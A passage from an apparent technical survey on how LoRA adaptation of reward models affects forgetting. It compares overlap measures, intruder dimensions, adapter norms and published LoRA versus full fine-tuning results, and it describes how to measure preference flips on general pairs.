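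$$\rho_k=\frac{\|U_kU_k^\top\Delta W\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}$$

The score is 0 for an update entirely outside the leading directions and 1 for one entirely inside them. A random update to a layer with 4,096 outputs would score about $k/4{,}096$, or 0.03 for $k=128$. This random score is a more useful baseline than 0.

The OPLoRA training method removes the leading directions from both sides of the update. The new matrix then provably maps the $k$ leading input directions to exactly the same outputs as $W_0$. Removing only the output directions would not be enough, because for an input along a leading direction, the update could still change the output along the other directions.

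But $\rho_k$ measures only the output side. An update that responds strongly to the most important input direction but sends the result to a minor output direction scores zero, the best possible value. The disturbance formula depends on the input side, so it makes sense to calculate the same share there too, $\|\Delta W V_k\|_F^2/\|\Delta W\|_F^2$, where $V_k$ holds the leading input directions. Even this is a stand-in for real inputs, because the leading input directions are the ones $W_0$ amplifies most, and general text may vary mostly along others.

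The evidence linking $\rho_k$ to retention is thin. Xiong and Xie compared six adapter methods and found that those with lower overlap retained more on three tests outside the training domain, but they measured overlap in only one of the 160 matrices they adapted, in the first layer of Llama-2-7B. OPLoRA with $k=128$ brought $\rho_{128}$ down to 0.003 but usually improved retention only slightly. Its average gain over plain LoRA on the three tests was between 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points in five of the six comparisons and 2.0 points in the other. With $k=16$, one Llama model scored exactly the same as with plain LoRA on all three tests.

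PiSSA, which initialises the adapter from the leading singular directions of $W_0$, had the highest overlap. It often retained the least, but in some runs it seems to have broken the model altogether. After training on commonsense questions, its Llama model scored 28.3% on HellaSwag, a four-choice commonsense test on which the other five methods scored about 75%. Xiong and Xie used the same learning rate for every method, which may have been too high for PiSSA.

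### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues worry about nearly the opposite kind of update. They looked for strong directions in the adapted matrix that don't resemble any direction in the pretrained matrix, and called these intruder dimensions.

To find intruder directions, they compute the singular value decompositions of $W_0$ and the adapted matrix $W_0+\Delta W$. They compare each of the adapted matrix's 10 leading output directions with every output direction of $W_0$. A direction counts as an intruder if its highest cosine similarity is below a threshold, such as 0.5. The comparison should use absolute values because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. They repeat this for every matrix and add up the counts.

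A direction can be nearly orthogonal to each of the pretrained ones even though together they span the whole space. For example, a vector spread evenly over 4,096 directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each. The rank-one update in the earlier example, which has a singular value of 2 compared with 1 for every direction of $W_0$, would create an intruder if its direction were spread out in this way.

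LoRA produced intruders in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, but not at rank 2,048 when trained on mathematics. Full fine-tuning produced almost none among the 10 leading directions. Higher learning rates produced more intruders, as did fixing alpha at 8 instead of raising it with the rank. In a RoBERTa model trained at several learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on pretraining text, which measured forgetting. In Llama-2-7B the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either model.

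Those correlations could arise just because longer and more aggressive training increases everything at once. So Shuttleworth and colleagues tested the cause directly. In each matrix they found the strongest intruder, with singular value $\sigma_i$ and directions $u_i$ and $v_i$, and rescaled it after training:

$$W=W_0+\Delta W+(\lambda-1)\,\sigma_i u_iv_i^\top$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ changes nothing, and setting $\lambda=0$ removes the intruder. The table shows some of the results, with both changes given as percentages of the value before rescaling. Forgetting is the rise in pretraining loss that fine-tuning caused.

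| Model and new task | Rank | $\lambda$ | Change in task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | 0.5 | −2.7% | −13.7% |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | −13.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.5 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.5 | −6.6% | −40.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 16 | 0.5 | −0.6% | −24.4% |
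| Llama-2-7B, code | 64 | 0.7 | +0.3% | −4.3% |

Mild rescaling often removed much of the forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy. Stronger rescaling gave a worse trade-off. In the rank-1 entailment model, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced accuracy by another 16 points and didn't reduce forgetting any further.

As a control, shrinking a neighbouring pretrained direction with a similar singular value increased forgetting. This rules out that shrinking any strong direction reduces forgetting. It doesn't show that intruders are worse than the rest of the update, because an intruder consists mostly of what training added, so shrinking it partly undoes the training. Comparing shrinking the intruders with lowering alpha, which shrinks the whole update, would separate the two explanations.

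This is still the best causal evidence linking the shape of an update to forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues also report that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning at the same accuracy, so intruders are better suited to comparing LoRA runs with each other than with full fine-tuning. When two adapted models do equally well on the new task, they suggest choosing the one with fewer intruders, which can be counted without test data. This is a reasonable guess for reward models, but they measured loss on text prediction, and a direction that harms text prediction may not change which of two responses gets the higher reward.

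The overlap measure and the intruder count can contradict each other. A strong update spread over thousands of minor output directions has a $\rho_k$ near zero, which makes it look safe, but it creates an intruder. Designers of LoRA variants have also made opposite choices. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* notes that MiLoRA starts its adapters in the minor singular directions of $W_0$ and PiSSA in the leading ones. PiSSA's poor retention doesn't show which measure is more reliable, because Shuttleworth and colleagues found that it also produces many intruders. Both measures compare the update with $W_0$, but the disturbance depends on how the update relates to the inputs.

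### Weight distance under different optimisers

A comparison of two optimisers by Qu and colleagues tests whether training methods that move the weights further from their starting values cause more forgetting. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, while Muon adjusts each step so that all its singular values are nearly equal. The "PE" version of Muon equalises them more accurately. Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics, using rank-8 adapters for the LoRA runs, and then gave it five general tests.

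| Training | Distance from starting weights (Adam = 1) | Mathematics accuracy | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 63.5% |
| Full, Adam | 1.00 | 61.7% | 56.8% |
| Full, Muon | 2.37 | 57.4% | 55.4% |
| Full, Muon-PE | 2.71 | 57.9% | 54.1% |
| LoRA, Adam | 1.00 | 59.6% | 57.7% |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.83 | 59.6% | 56.9% |
| LoRA, Muon-PE | 0.91 | 59.2% | 56.4% |

The distances for full fine-tuning and for LoRA have different units, so they can be compared only within each group. In full fine-tuning, more distance goes with more forgetting, as expected. With LoRA, Muon moved the weights 17% less than Adam and learned the mathematics equally well, but scored 0.8 points lower on the general tests. Choosing the adapter with the smallest norm would therefore have meant choosing one that forgot more.

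The differences are small, even when averaged over three training runs. Qu and colleagues also chose these tests because fine-tuning lowered the scores on them, and left out two others on which the scores rose.

Muon's more even updates may explain the result. Two updates with the same Frobenius norm can involve a few strong directions or many weaker ones, and general inputs may overlap with more of the directions when there are many. Qu and colleagues found that the factors $A$ and $B$ were more evenly spread under Muon, with a stable rank (the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm) of about 6 to 7, compared with 3 to 5 under Adam. But the stable ranks of $A$ and $B$, like their norms, can change with $R$ even though the update $BA$ stays the same, so the stable rank of $BA$ would be more informative.

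### Norms and retention in 27 adapters

Davion and Rui trained a larger set of 27 adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by self-distillation, in which a model learns to match a frozen copy of itself that sees extra help with each question, such as a worked solution or a critique. They trained one adapter for each combination of nine kinds of help and three datasets (logic, multi-step factual questions and mathematics). All had rank 16, an alpha of 32 and the same number of training steps. The adapter norms ranged from 1.75 to 3.32, and average accuracy on five general benchmarks fell by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

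Davion and Rui don't report how norm and retention were related, but their published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.50 between norm and accuracy loss. The relationship is loose, since the adapter with the smallest norm and one with a norm of 3.18 both lost 1.5 points, while one with a norm of 2.56 lost only 0.4.

The strength of the relationship also depends on the training data. The correlation is 0.70 among the mathematics adapters, 0.33 among the logic adapters, and 0.02 among the factual-question adapters. These numbers are rough because each group has only nine adapters, with one training run per adapter. Still, a threshold that works for adapters trained on one domain could easily fail for adapters trained on another.

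Effective rank predicted the loss of accuracy no better, with a correlation of about −0.31. If anything, models with more evenly spread updates forgot less, the reverse of what the explanation for Muon would suggest. Measuring the models' outputs was no more successful. Davion and Rui calculated how far each model's word probabilities had moved from the original's. The total movement per response had a correlation of 0.48 with the loss of accuracy, and the average movement per token had a correlation of 0.19.

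Most of the forgetting in these adapters was on two benchmarks, one for following instructions, where scores fell by up to 8.3 points, and one for writing code, where they fell by up to 6.1. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, never changed by more than about 0.2. A single norm can't show which abilities an adapter has damaged.

The direction of the updates did reflect what the models had trained on. Davion and Rui treated each adapter's whole update as one long vector and measured the cosine between pairs. Within a dataset, the cosine averaged 0.57 for adapters that had the same type of help from different sources, and 0.26 for those that had different types of help from the same source. For adapters from different datasets, it was 0.03. A developer can calculate this from small matrices too, because the dot product of $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$ is $\mathrm{tr}(B_1^\top B_2\,A_2A_1^\top)$.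 If an earlier medical adapter is known to have damaged general preferences, a high cosine between it and a new adapter would be a reason to suspect the new one. A low cosine would not rule out damage, since updates in many other directions can also cause it.

### The reward head and other omissions

For a reward model, the adapter norm's most serious omission is the head, which developers usually train outside the adapter. Liu and colleagues' edits to reward heads flipped many preferences, but the adapter norm would be zero for those edits.

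Adding the change in the head to the overall norm wouldn't help much, because the head is one vector with 4,096 entries and the norm also covers hundreds of adapted matrices. If the adapters have a combined norm of 3 and a head of length 1 changes by 0.05, the total goes from 3 to 3.0004. But every reward is computed using the head, and in the toy model with three coordinates, a change of that size in the head was enough to reverse a preference.

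It is better to report the head separately, giving its angle as well as its length. Doubling every weight in a linear head changes it by 100% of its length and doubles every margin but reverses no preferences, while rotating it by a few degrees can reverse many. However, the head may have rotated to follow a shift in the hidden states, which could leave the preferences unchanged. Applying the starting head to the adapted states, as described earlier, separates the effect of the change in the head from that of the shift in hidden states on actual pairs.

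An adapter norm also leaves out any other weights that the developer trained in full, such as bias terms, normalisation weights or token embeddings. These should be in the saved files, where the developer can compare them with the originals. When a developer converts a language model into a reward model, the new head has no trained original, so the size of its change is not meaningful, and the adapter norm measures only how far the underlying language model has moved.

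## Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

In experiments, LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning in some settings but not in others. Theory doesn't guarantee an advantage, since a rank-one update can disturb a model's behaviour on general text more than a high-rank one. Many developers treat LoRA as a safeguard because of its reputation for forgetting less, but that reputation is not reliable enough to replace measuring hidden states or weights.

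### The experiments behind the claim

The main source is Biderman, Portes and colleagues' *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using both continued pretraining and instruction tuning for each subject. In continued pretraining, the model learned to predict raw text from up to 20 billion tokens of Python files or mathematical web pages. In instruction tuning, it learned from questions with answers, using about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, for up to 16 passes through the data. The adapters had a rank of 16, 64 or 256, with alpha at twice the rank, and covered all the main weight matrices in every layer.

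Biderman and colleagues measured learning with HumanEval (164 short programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). To measure forgetting, they averaged accuracy on three multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag (common sense), WinoGrande (identifying what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science). The table shows this average at the end of training, so higher scores mean less forgetting. Adapters that had trained only briefly scored about 65%, so the original model probably scored close to that.

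| Training | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 63.5% | 62.6% | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| Code, instruction tuning | 60.9% | 51.0% | 51.7% | 41.4% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 63.7% | 62.7% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 59.6% | 56.8% | 56.7% | 55.9% |

Every adapter retained much more than full fine-tuning did when trained on code, but the rank-256 adapters were at most a point better when trained on mathematics. The paper's text reports a small lead for LoRA in continued pretraining on mathematics, 61.6% against 61.3% for full fine-tuning, but the 61.3% comes from a model trained on only 16 billion tokens. After 20 billion tokens, full fine-tuning was slightly ahead.

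Lower-rank adapters generally forgot less, but they also learned less. After continued pretraining on code, the rank-16 adapter solved 16.2% of the HumanEval problems, the rank-256 adapter 22.4% and the fully fine-tuned model 26.3%. Because of this difference in learning, the lower forgetting is consistent with the finding that rank has no direct role in how much an update disturbs a layer.

Biderman and colleagues also tried adding weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to full fine-tuning on code. Neither reduced forgetting, and a rank-256 LoRA adapter learned as much as the fully fine-tuned models while forgetting less. Weight decay is a weak baseline, however, because it pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values, so there is little reason to expect it to preserve what the model learned before fine-tuning.

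### Comparing models that learned equally well

A model that learns less usually forgets less, whatever the training method, so a developer could also reduce forgetting in full fine-tuning by stopping early. It is therefore more useful to compare models that reached about the same score on the new task. Biderman and colleagues published enough intermediate results to do this, and the table pairs their LoRA checkpoints at rank 256 with full fine-tuning checkpoints that scored similarly.

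| Training | Method and duration | New task | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | Full, 4 billion tokens | 21.8% | 59.9% |
| | LoRA, 20 billion tokens | 22.4% | 61.7% |
| Code, instruction tuning | Full, 8 passes | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| | LoRA, 4 passes | 49.8% | 63.1% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | Full, 4 billion tokens | 22.4% | 62.9% |
| | LoRA, 16 billion tokens | 20.3% | 62.0% |
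| Mathematics, instruction tuning | Full, 2 passes | 64.1% | 59.9% |
| | LoRA, 4 passes | 62.5% | 59.9% |

For continued pretraining on code, matching shrinks LoRA's advantage from 7.2 points to 1.8, so most of the original gap came from LoRA learning less. For instruction tuning on code, learning less can't explain LoRA's 18.5-point advantage, though the size of that advantage depends on the checkpoint. After four passes, the fully fine-tuned model scored 47.0% on HumanEval and retained 51.2%. Against that checkpoint, LoRA's advantage narrows to 11.9 points, but it is still ahead on both measures.

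On mathematics, full fine-tuning looks slightly better. In continued pretraining it learned more and retained more, and in instruction tuning it learned more and retained the same amount. But this advantage depends on which points in training one compares. In instruction tuning, full fine-tuning scored 60.4% on GSM8K and 59.8% on retention after one pass, while LoRA scored 60.7% on both after two. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

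They also tested a broad mixture of chat, science, mathematics and code, which is closer to general preference data than either narrow subject. After two passes, full fine-tuning retained 66.0% and the adapters between 64.9% and 65.3%. By the sixth pass, full fine-tuning had fallen to 62.1%, while the adapters were between 62.9% and 65.7%. Full fine-tuning also performed best on the other tests after two passes, so a developer who stopped there would have had no reason to choose LoRA for retention.

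Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this more directly by training RoBERTa to similar accuracy with LoRA and full fine-tuning on six tasks, including sentiment, entailment and fact-checking. With alpha set to twice the rank, full fine-tuning raised the loss on pretraining text more than LoRA did for all six tasks.

On four tasks, every adapter came within 1.1 points of full fine-tuning's accuracy. On WinoGrande and a test of social commonsense, some adapters were more than 3 points behind. These results are still good evidence that LoRA can forget less without learning less, at least in a small model on fairly easy tasks. The paper's Llama-2-7B results add less evidence because Biderman and colleagues supplied those models.

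### Settings in which LoRA forgot more

In the same RoBERTa experiments, Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on entailment at several learning rates. The adapters reached similar accuracy after five passes through the training data, but those trained with large learning rates forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model.

Fixing alpha at 8, instead of raising it with the rank, made high-rank adapters forget much more of the pretraining text, again with almost the same accuracy on the new task. A smaller alpha shrinks the update for given $A$ and $B$, but a higher learning rate may explain part of the extra forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues kept the product of alpha and the learning rate constant in their main experiments. If they did the same here, a rank-64 adapter with an alpha of 8 had 16 times the learning rate of one with an alpha of 128.

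Repeated adaptation also reversed the usual result that LoRA forgets less. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the six tasks one after another, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. After each stage, they retrained a classification head for every task before testing, so a mismatch with an old head can't explain the losses. LoRA lost accuracy on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the lowest ranks lost it fastest. This is compatible with Wu's finding that merged adapters forgot less than one shared adapter, because Wu did not test full fine-tuning.

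This matters to a developer who specialises a reward model for medicine, merges the adapter, and then specialises the merged model for law. Each adapter might do little damage by itself, but the total could become serious. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping the adapters separate, so each starts from the original weights.

### Is the learning rate responsible?

If a large learning rate can make LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning, a small one might make full fine-tuning forget as little as LoRA. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue roughly this in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They fine-tuned language models on medical calculations from patient notes and on matching products to shopping queries. A learning rate of 0.000001 preserved much more of the models' general ability than the larger rates common in earlier studies, such as 0.000005 and 0.00002, usually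 with similar accuracy on the new task.

They also derive a limit on how much the loss on general text can rise. Leaving out the technical assumptions, it has the form

$$\text{rise in general loss} \le k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda,$$

where $\Delta$ is the required improvement on the new task, $\lambda$ is the size of each training step, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. For the same improvement, smaller steps give a lower limit. The first term doesn't shrink with the step size, however, so small steps can't guarantee that nothing is lost. In some of the experiments, general ability still fell at the smallest rate, and in others the new task suffered noticeably.

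The learning rates that Biderman and colleagues used fit this explanation. On code, LoRA's rate was the same as full fine-tuning's in continued pretraining and, for the rank-256 adapter, twice as high in instruction tuning. On mathematics, it was four times as high in continued pretraining and five times as high in instruction tuning. LoRA had its clear advantage on code, where its rate was lowest relative to full fine-tuning's. But with only four comparisons, the difference in subject could equally well be the cause. Code is further than mathematical English from most of what the model had seen before, and Biderman and colleagues found that training on code caused more forgetting in general.

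They chose learning rates by accuracy on the new task, which is sensible but may have hurt retention more in full fine-tuning than in LoRA. For full fine-tuning on code, two other rates reached at least 90% of the best HumanEval score, and one of them might have caused less forgetting while learning only slightly less. They found no such alternative for LoRA, whose accuracy dropped quickly as the rate moved away from the best one.

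Lin and colleagues compared LoRA with other methods, but the comparison is unfair to LoRA because they used the same very small learning rate for every method. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rates were about ten times those of full fine-tuning. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran more than 3,000 experiments for *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* and found LoRA more sensitive to the learning rate than to its other settings. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, LoRA averaged 18.1% on the medical task over three models, against 53.4% for full fine-tuning. The adapters had probably not trained enough.

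LoRA also had the lower average on general tests, 49.0% against 69.2% for full fine-tuning. Most of the gap comes from Gemma-3-4B, where LoRA scored 12.4% and full fine-tuning 67.3%. LoRA trailed by 2.0 and 3.7 points on the two Qwen models. A model that had learned so little would not normally lose this much general ability, so something may have gone wrong in the Gemma run. I would therefore not treat the average as evidence about the effect of low rank.

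*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) includes a fairer comparison, using Qwen3-4B trained on Galician. The win rate in the table is how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's, with ties counted as half a win, so the original model would score 50%. The other columns show percentage-point changes on general tests. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU tests broad knowledge.

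| Method | Win rate in Galician | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | IFEval | MMLU | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.0% | −10.0 | −11.6 | −25.1 | −10.4 | −14.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, small learning rate | 77.5% | +0.1 | −2.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| LoRA | 90.5% | −10.8 | +5.1 | −45.6 | −2.1 | −13.4 |

LoRA and full fine-tuning learned about equally well, and their average losses from forgetting differed by less than a point. Lowering the learning rate removed nearly all of the forgetting but also much of the learning. The tradeoff was better on a second model, where lowering the rate cut the average loss from 8.5 points to 1.8 and reduced the win rate only from 97.0% to 94.0%.

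The averages are similar, but the two methods damaged the model in very different ways. LoRA kept most of the model's broad knowledge but lost almost twice as much of its ability to follow instructions as full fine-tuning did. That could be worse for a general reward model, because judging a response often means checking whether it did what the prompt asked. Whether LoRA forgets less here depends on which tests go into the average.

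### Newer comparisons

*PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA and other parameter-efficient methods on mathematics and medicine. Its general tests cover instruction following, factual questions and difficult reasoning. The table gives changes in percentage points after supervised training, with LoRA at rank 32, the highest rank tested.

| Model and subject | Full: new task | Full: general | LoRA: new task | LoRA: general |
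|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | +15.3 | −12.7 | +10.1 | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | +7.3 | −12.6 | +3.1 | −11.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | +6.3 | −13.2 | −1.7 | −15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medicine | +2.8 | −30.7 | −2.1 | −26.1 |

In Qwen, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning, which fits the usual description of it. In Llama, LoRA made the model worse at the subjects it was trained on, and on mathematics it also forgot more than full fine-tuning. This was true at all four ranks, from 4 to 32. A method that learns less therefore doesn't always forget less. Because the two methods never reached the same score on the new task, we can't tell from these results which has the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

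The training objective affected forgetting more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. When Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of supervised examples, general scores never fell by more than 5.0 points, and LoRA and full fine-tuning stayed within 1.7 points of each other. Reward models learn from pairwise comparisons instead, so neither the supervised nor the reinforcement learning results give a good estimate of how much a reward model would forget.

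Two LoRA runs with the same rank and data can also forget very different amounts. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* tests a method that protects the adapter weights to which older abilities are most sensitive. It first computes the gradients on a few batches of older tasks and squares them to get an importance $F_i$ for each adapter weight $\theta_i$. Training then adds the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2,$$

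where $\theta_i^0$ is the weight's initial value and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Important weights become expensive to move, while the others remain free. The method's name, Laplace regularisation, comes from the statistical approximation behind this formula.

In the school-mathematics experiments described earlier, which used rank-16 adapters on Llama-3.2-3B, a strong Laplace penalty raised accuracy on the older tasks from 60.9% with plain LoRA to 64.9%, and lowered accuracy on the new task only from 24.8% to 24.0%. A strong uniform penalty, which treated all weights alike, kept accuracy on the older tasks slightly higher, at 65.7%, but cut accuracy on the new task to 18.4%. The Laplace penalty's importance scores helped much less when the penalties were mild, with accuracy on the older tasks only 0.2 points higher than under the uniform penalty and similar accuracy on the new task.

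These results compare LoRA methods with each other, so they don't settle whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. They do show that some of plain LoRA's forgetting is avoidable. The method worked with only a single batch of old data from each of three datasets, and importance scores from just one dataset also reduced forgetting on the other two. For a reward model, a developer could try computing the scores from general preference pairs.

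### From benchmarks to preferences

None of these studies trained a reward model. They measured accuracy on knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following tests, or loss on ordinary text, and each of these could stay the same while a reward model's preferences changed.

Multiple-choice tests resemble preference comparisons because the model scores several answers and picks the highest. But multiple-choice questions have one correct answer, whereas general preference pairs often contain two acceptable responses that differ in tone, detail or caution. These pairs probably have smaller score margins, so their rankings would flip more easily.

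The reward head is a more serious obstacle to applying this result to reward models. In Biderman and colleagues' experiments, LoRA changed the layers inside the network but left the output layer frozen, while full fine-tuning could change both. Some of LoRA's advantage on the old tasks may therefore have come from the unchanged output layer. A LoRA reward model usually lacks this benefit because developers train its head in full.

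The RoBERTa experiments avoid the problem in a different way. Learning a classification task requires a new head, but Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting by how well the model predicted words, which doesn't use that head. A specialised reward model, by contrast, uses the same head to learn the medical preferences and to score general pairs afterwards.

LoRA might even change the head more than full fine-tuning does. LoRA usually needs a learning rate about ten times as high, and the head gets that rate too unless the developer sets a separate one. Suppose a head has 4,096 weights and a length of 1, and an optimiser such as Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate at every step. After 100 steps in the same direction, the head would have moved by 0.064 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and by 0.64 at 0.0001. Real steps partly cancel, so both numbers are too high, but the tenfold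 difference could remain.

Biderman and colleagues advise developers who train a language model's input and output layers in full alongside LoRA to give those layers a learning rate 2 to 10 times lower than the adapter's, because a single rate makes training unstable. A reward head is much smaller than a language model's output layer, so the same ratio may not be ideal, but a separate rate for the head seems worth trying.

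LoRA may also fall less far behind full fine-tuning in how much it learns when the model is a reward model. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, summarising a blog post on when LoRA can match full fine-tuning, recommends a rank of 256 for supervised training on datasets of typical size, but only 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning, where each attempt provides roughly one bit of information. A preference label also provides at most one bit. If the same reasoning applies to reward models, even a low-rank adapter could learn medical preferences as well as full fine-tuning would, but LoRA would then lose whatever protection against forgetting came from learning less.

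These considerations make LoRA a reasonable choice for specialising a reward model, but using it is weak evidence that the model's general preferences have survived. The best results for LoRA, from instruction tuning on code and from RoBERTa, suggest that constraining the adapted layers can reduce forgetting, but they provide no evidence about the reward head.

A fair test would train LoRA and full fine-tuning from the same general reward model on the same medical pairs, with learning rates tuned separately. It would compare checkpoints that are equally accurate on held-out medical pairs and count their flips on general pairs. Each method should also be run with the starting head frozen. If LoRA causes fewer flips only when the head is frozen, its low-rank limit protects the hidden states, but ordinary training of the head cancels the benefit.

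## How to check an internal measure against changed preferences

Scoring general preference pairs with both the starting reward model and the adapted one directly tests whether adaptation has preserved the model's general preferences. Developers can use the same scores to test CKA, probes and adapter norms. An internal measure is worth using only if it predicts changes in preferences that developers would otherwise miss or find only with more effort.

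### What to measure directly

Measuring accuracy requires labelled responses, and *RewardBench 2* is still a reasonable source. It has 1,865 prompts in six categories: focus, meaning whether a response answers the prompt (495), factuality (475), safety (450), mathematics (183), precise instructions such as avoiding the letter u (160), and ties, where several answers are equally good (102). Outside the ties category, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and the model must give the right one the highest reward, so random guessing scores 25%. The overall score weights the six categories equally, which makes a precise-instruction prompt count about three times as much as a focus prompt, so reporting each category separately is better.

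Scoring four responses at once can hide flips. If the right response falls from second place to fourth, the model is marked wrong both times, even though two pairs have flipped. *EnGRICH* (2026) splits the 1,763 prompts outside the ties category into 5,289 pairs, which is better for counting flips. The three pairs from each prompt share a response and will tend to flip together, so error margins should be calculated with the prompt, not the pair, as the sampling unit.

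The difficulty of the pairs also affects how much drift a test shows. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes the original RewardBench as close to saturation. Easy pairs probably have large margins, so a test made only of them would understate drift. *RMGAP* (2026) is much harder, and the best of 24 reward models judges only 70% of its pairs correctly. Many of the flips on it might be between near-ties.

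The flip rate is the share of general pairs for which the preferred response changes. Rounding can flip a near-tie even when the weights are identical, so it helps to run the starting model twice with different batch sizes and count the flips.

With many responses per prompt, the developer can compare whole rankings. If there are no ties and $f$ is the share of pairs that flipped, Kendall's rank correlation is $1-2f$. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, so six flips give a correlation of 0.90. A developer who keeps only the best of the 16 should also check whether the top response has changed, because one flip between the top two matters more than several near the bottom.

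Rewards can change a great deal without affecting any of these rankings. Suppose that for a prompt $x$ the adapted reward is

$$r'(x,y)=g_x\big(r(x,y)\big),$$

where $g_x$ is strictly increasing. Then $r'(x,a)>r'(x,b)$ exactly when $r(x,a)>r(x,b)$, so no pair flips and the rank correlation is 1. The function can differ from prompt to prompt, because a preference only ever compares responses to the same prompt.

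Such a change can still matter in reinforcement learning, which maximises average reward. Suppose one language model writes responses with rewards of 0 and 3 equally often, and another always gets 2. The averages are 1.5 and 2. Squaring the rewards keeps the responses in the same order, but the averages become 4.5 and 4, so the first model now looks better. It is therefore worth also reporting how the margins changed, including their average, their spread and the share close to zero.

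### How net accuracy hides flips

Suppose two adapters each lose two points of accuracy on 1,000 general pairs.

| | Adapter A | Adapter B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before, wrong after | 70 | 30 |
| Wrong before, right after | 50 | 10 |
| Net loss | 20 | 20 |
| Flips | 120 | 40 |
| McNemar statistic | 3.3 | 10 |
| 95% interval for the change in accuracy | −4.1 to +0.1 points | −3.2 to −0.8 points |

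McNemar's test uses only the pairs that flipped. With $b$ pairs turning wrong and $c$ turning right, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

McNemar's test squares the difference between the number of correct-to-incorrect flips and the number of incorrect-to-correct flips, then divides by the total number of flips. If flips were equally likely to go either way, the result would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. With a surplus of 20 correct-to-incorrect flips, the result is about 3.3 for adapter A, which had 120 flips, and 10 for adapter B, which had 40. So adapter B has clearly lost accuracy, and adapter A may not have.

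But adapter A changed three times as many judgments. A developer who looked only at statistical significance would reject B and accept A, so a report on an adapter should give both $b$ and $c$.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count what language models gain separately from what they forget. They argue that knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Similarly, a reward model's better judgments about mathematics don't compensate for worse ones about safety.

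They also subtract the flips that lucky guessing would produce. A model that guessed at random on two-choice questions, both before and after training, would show 25% "forgetting" without having known anything. That correction doesn't carry over well to reward models, because a reward model gives the same pair essentially the same rewards every time. A more useful baseline is the flip rate of an adapter trained on more general pairs, which shows how much any further training disturbs the model.

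### Reward models tested before and after specialisation

In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test. They trained a general reward model from LLaMA-7B on pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, then specialised it for different domains. To make the specialised data, they had ChatGPT answer 13,000 prompts as a researcher, a corporate manager, a talk-show host and a poet. They treated each role as a domain and labelled its answers as preferred over the others in that domain's training pairs. In a fifth domain, "Normal", they labelled the original answers from the Alpaca dataset as preferred. An older GPT-3 model had written those answers.

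The table gives accuracy on four sets of general pairs. The general model had trained on the first two.

| Specialised in | Helpful | Harmless | WebGPT | GPT-4-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 73.0% | 72.5% | 64.0% | 90.8% |
| Academy | 70.7% | 73.5% | 64.0% | 87.8% |
| Business | 70.3% | 73.4% | 61.0% | 86.8% |
| Entertainment | 71.7% | 70.8% | 55.3% | 77.8% |
| Literature and art | 72.7% | 72.8% | 62.4% | 89.1% |
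| Normal | 68.2% | 73.3% | 39.0% | 33.1% |

The Normal model did much worse than guessing on GPT-4-LLM, where its preferences must have flipped on at least 57% of the pairs. Anyone tracking only helpfulness and harmlessness would have missed this, because the model looked mostly fine on both. The flips probably happened because GPT-4-LLM compares answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a weaker model, while the Normal pairs taught the reward model to prefer an older model's answers to ChatGPT's.

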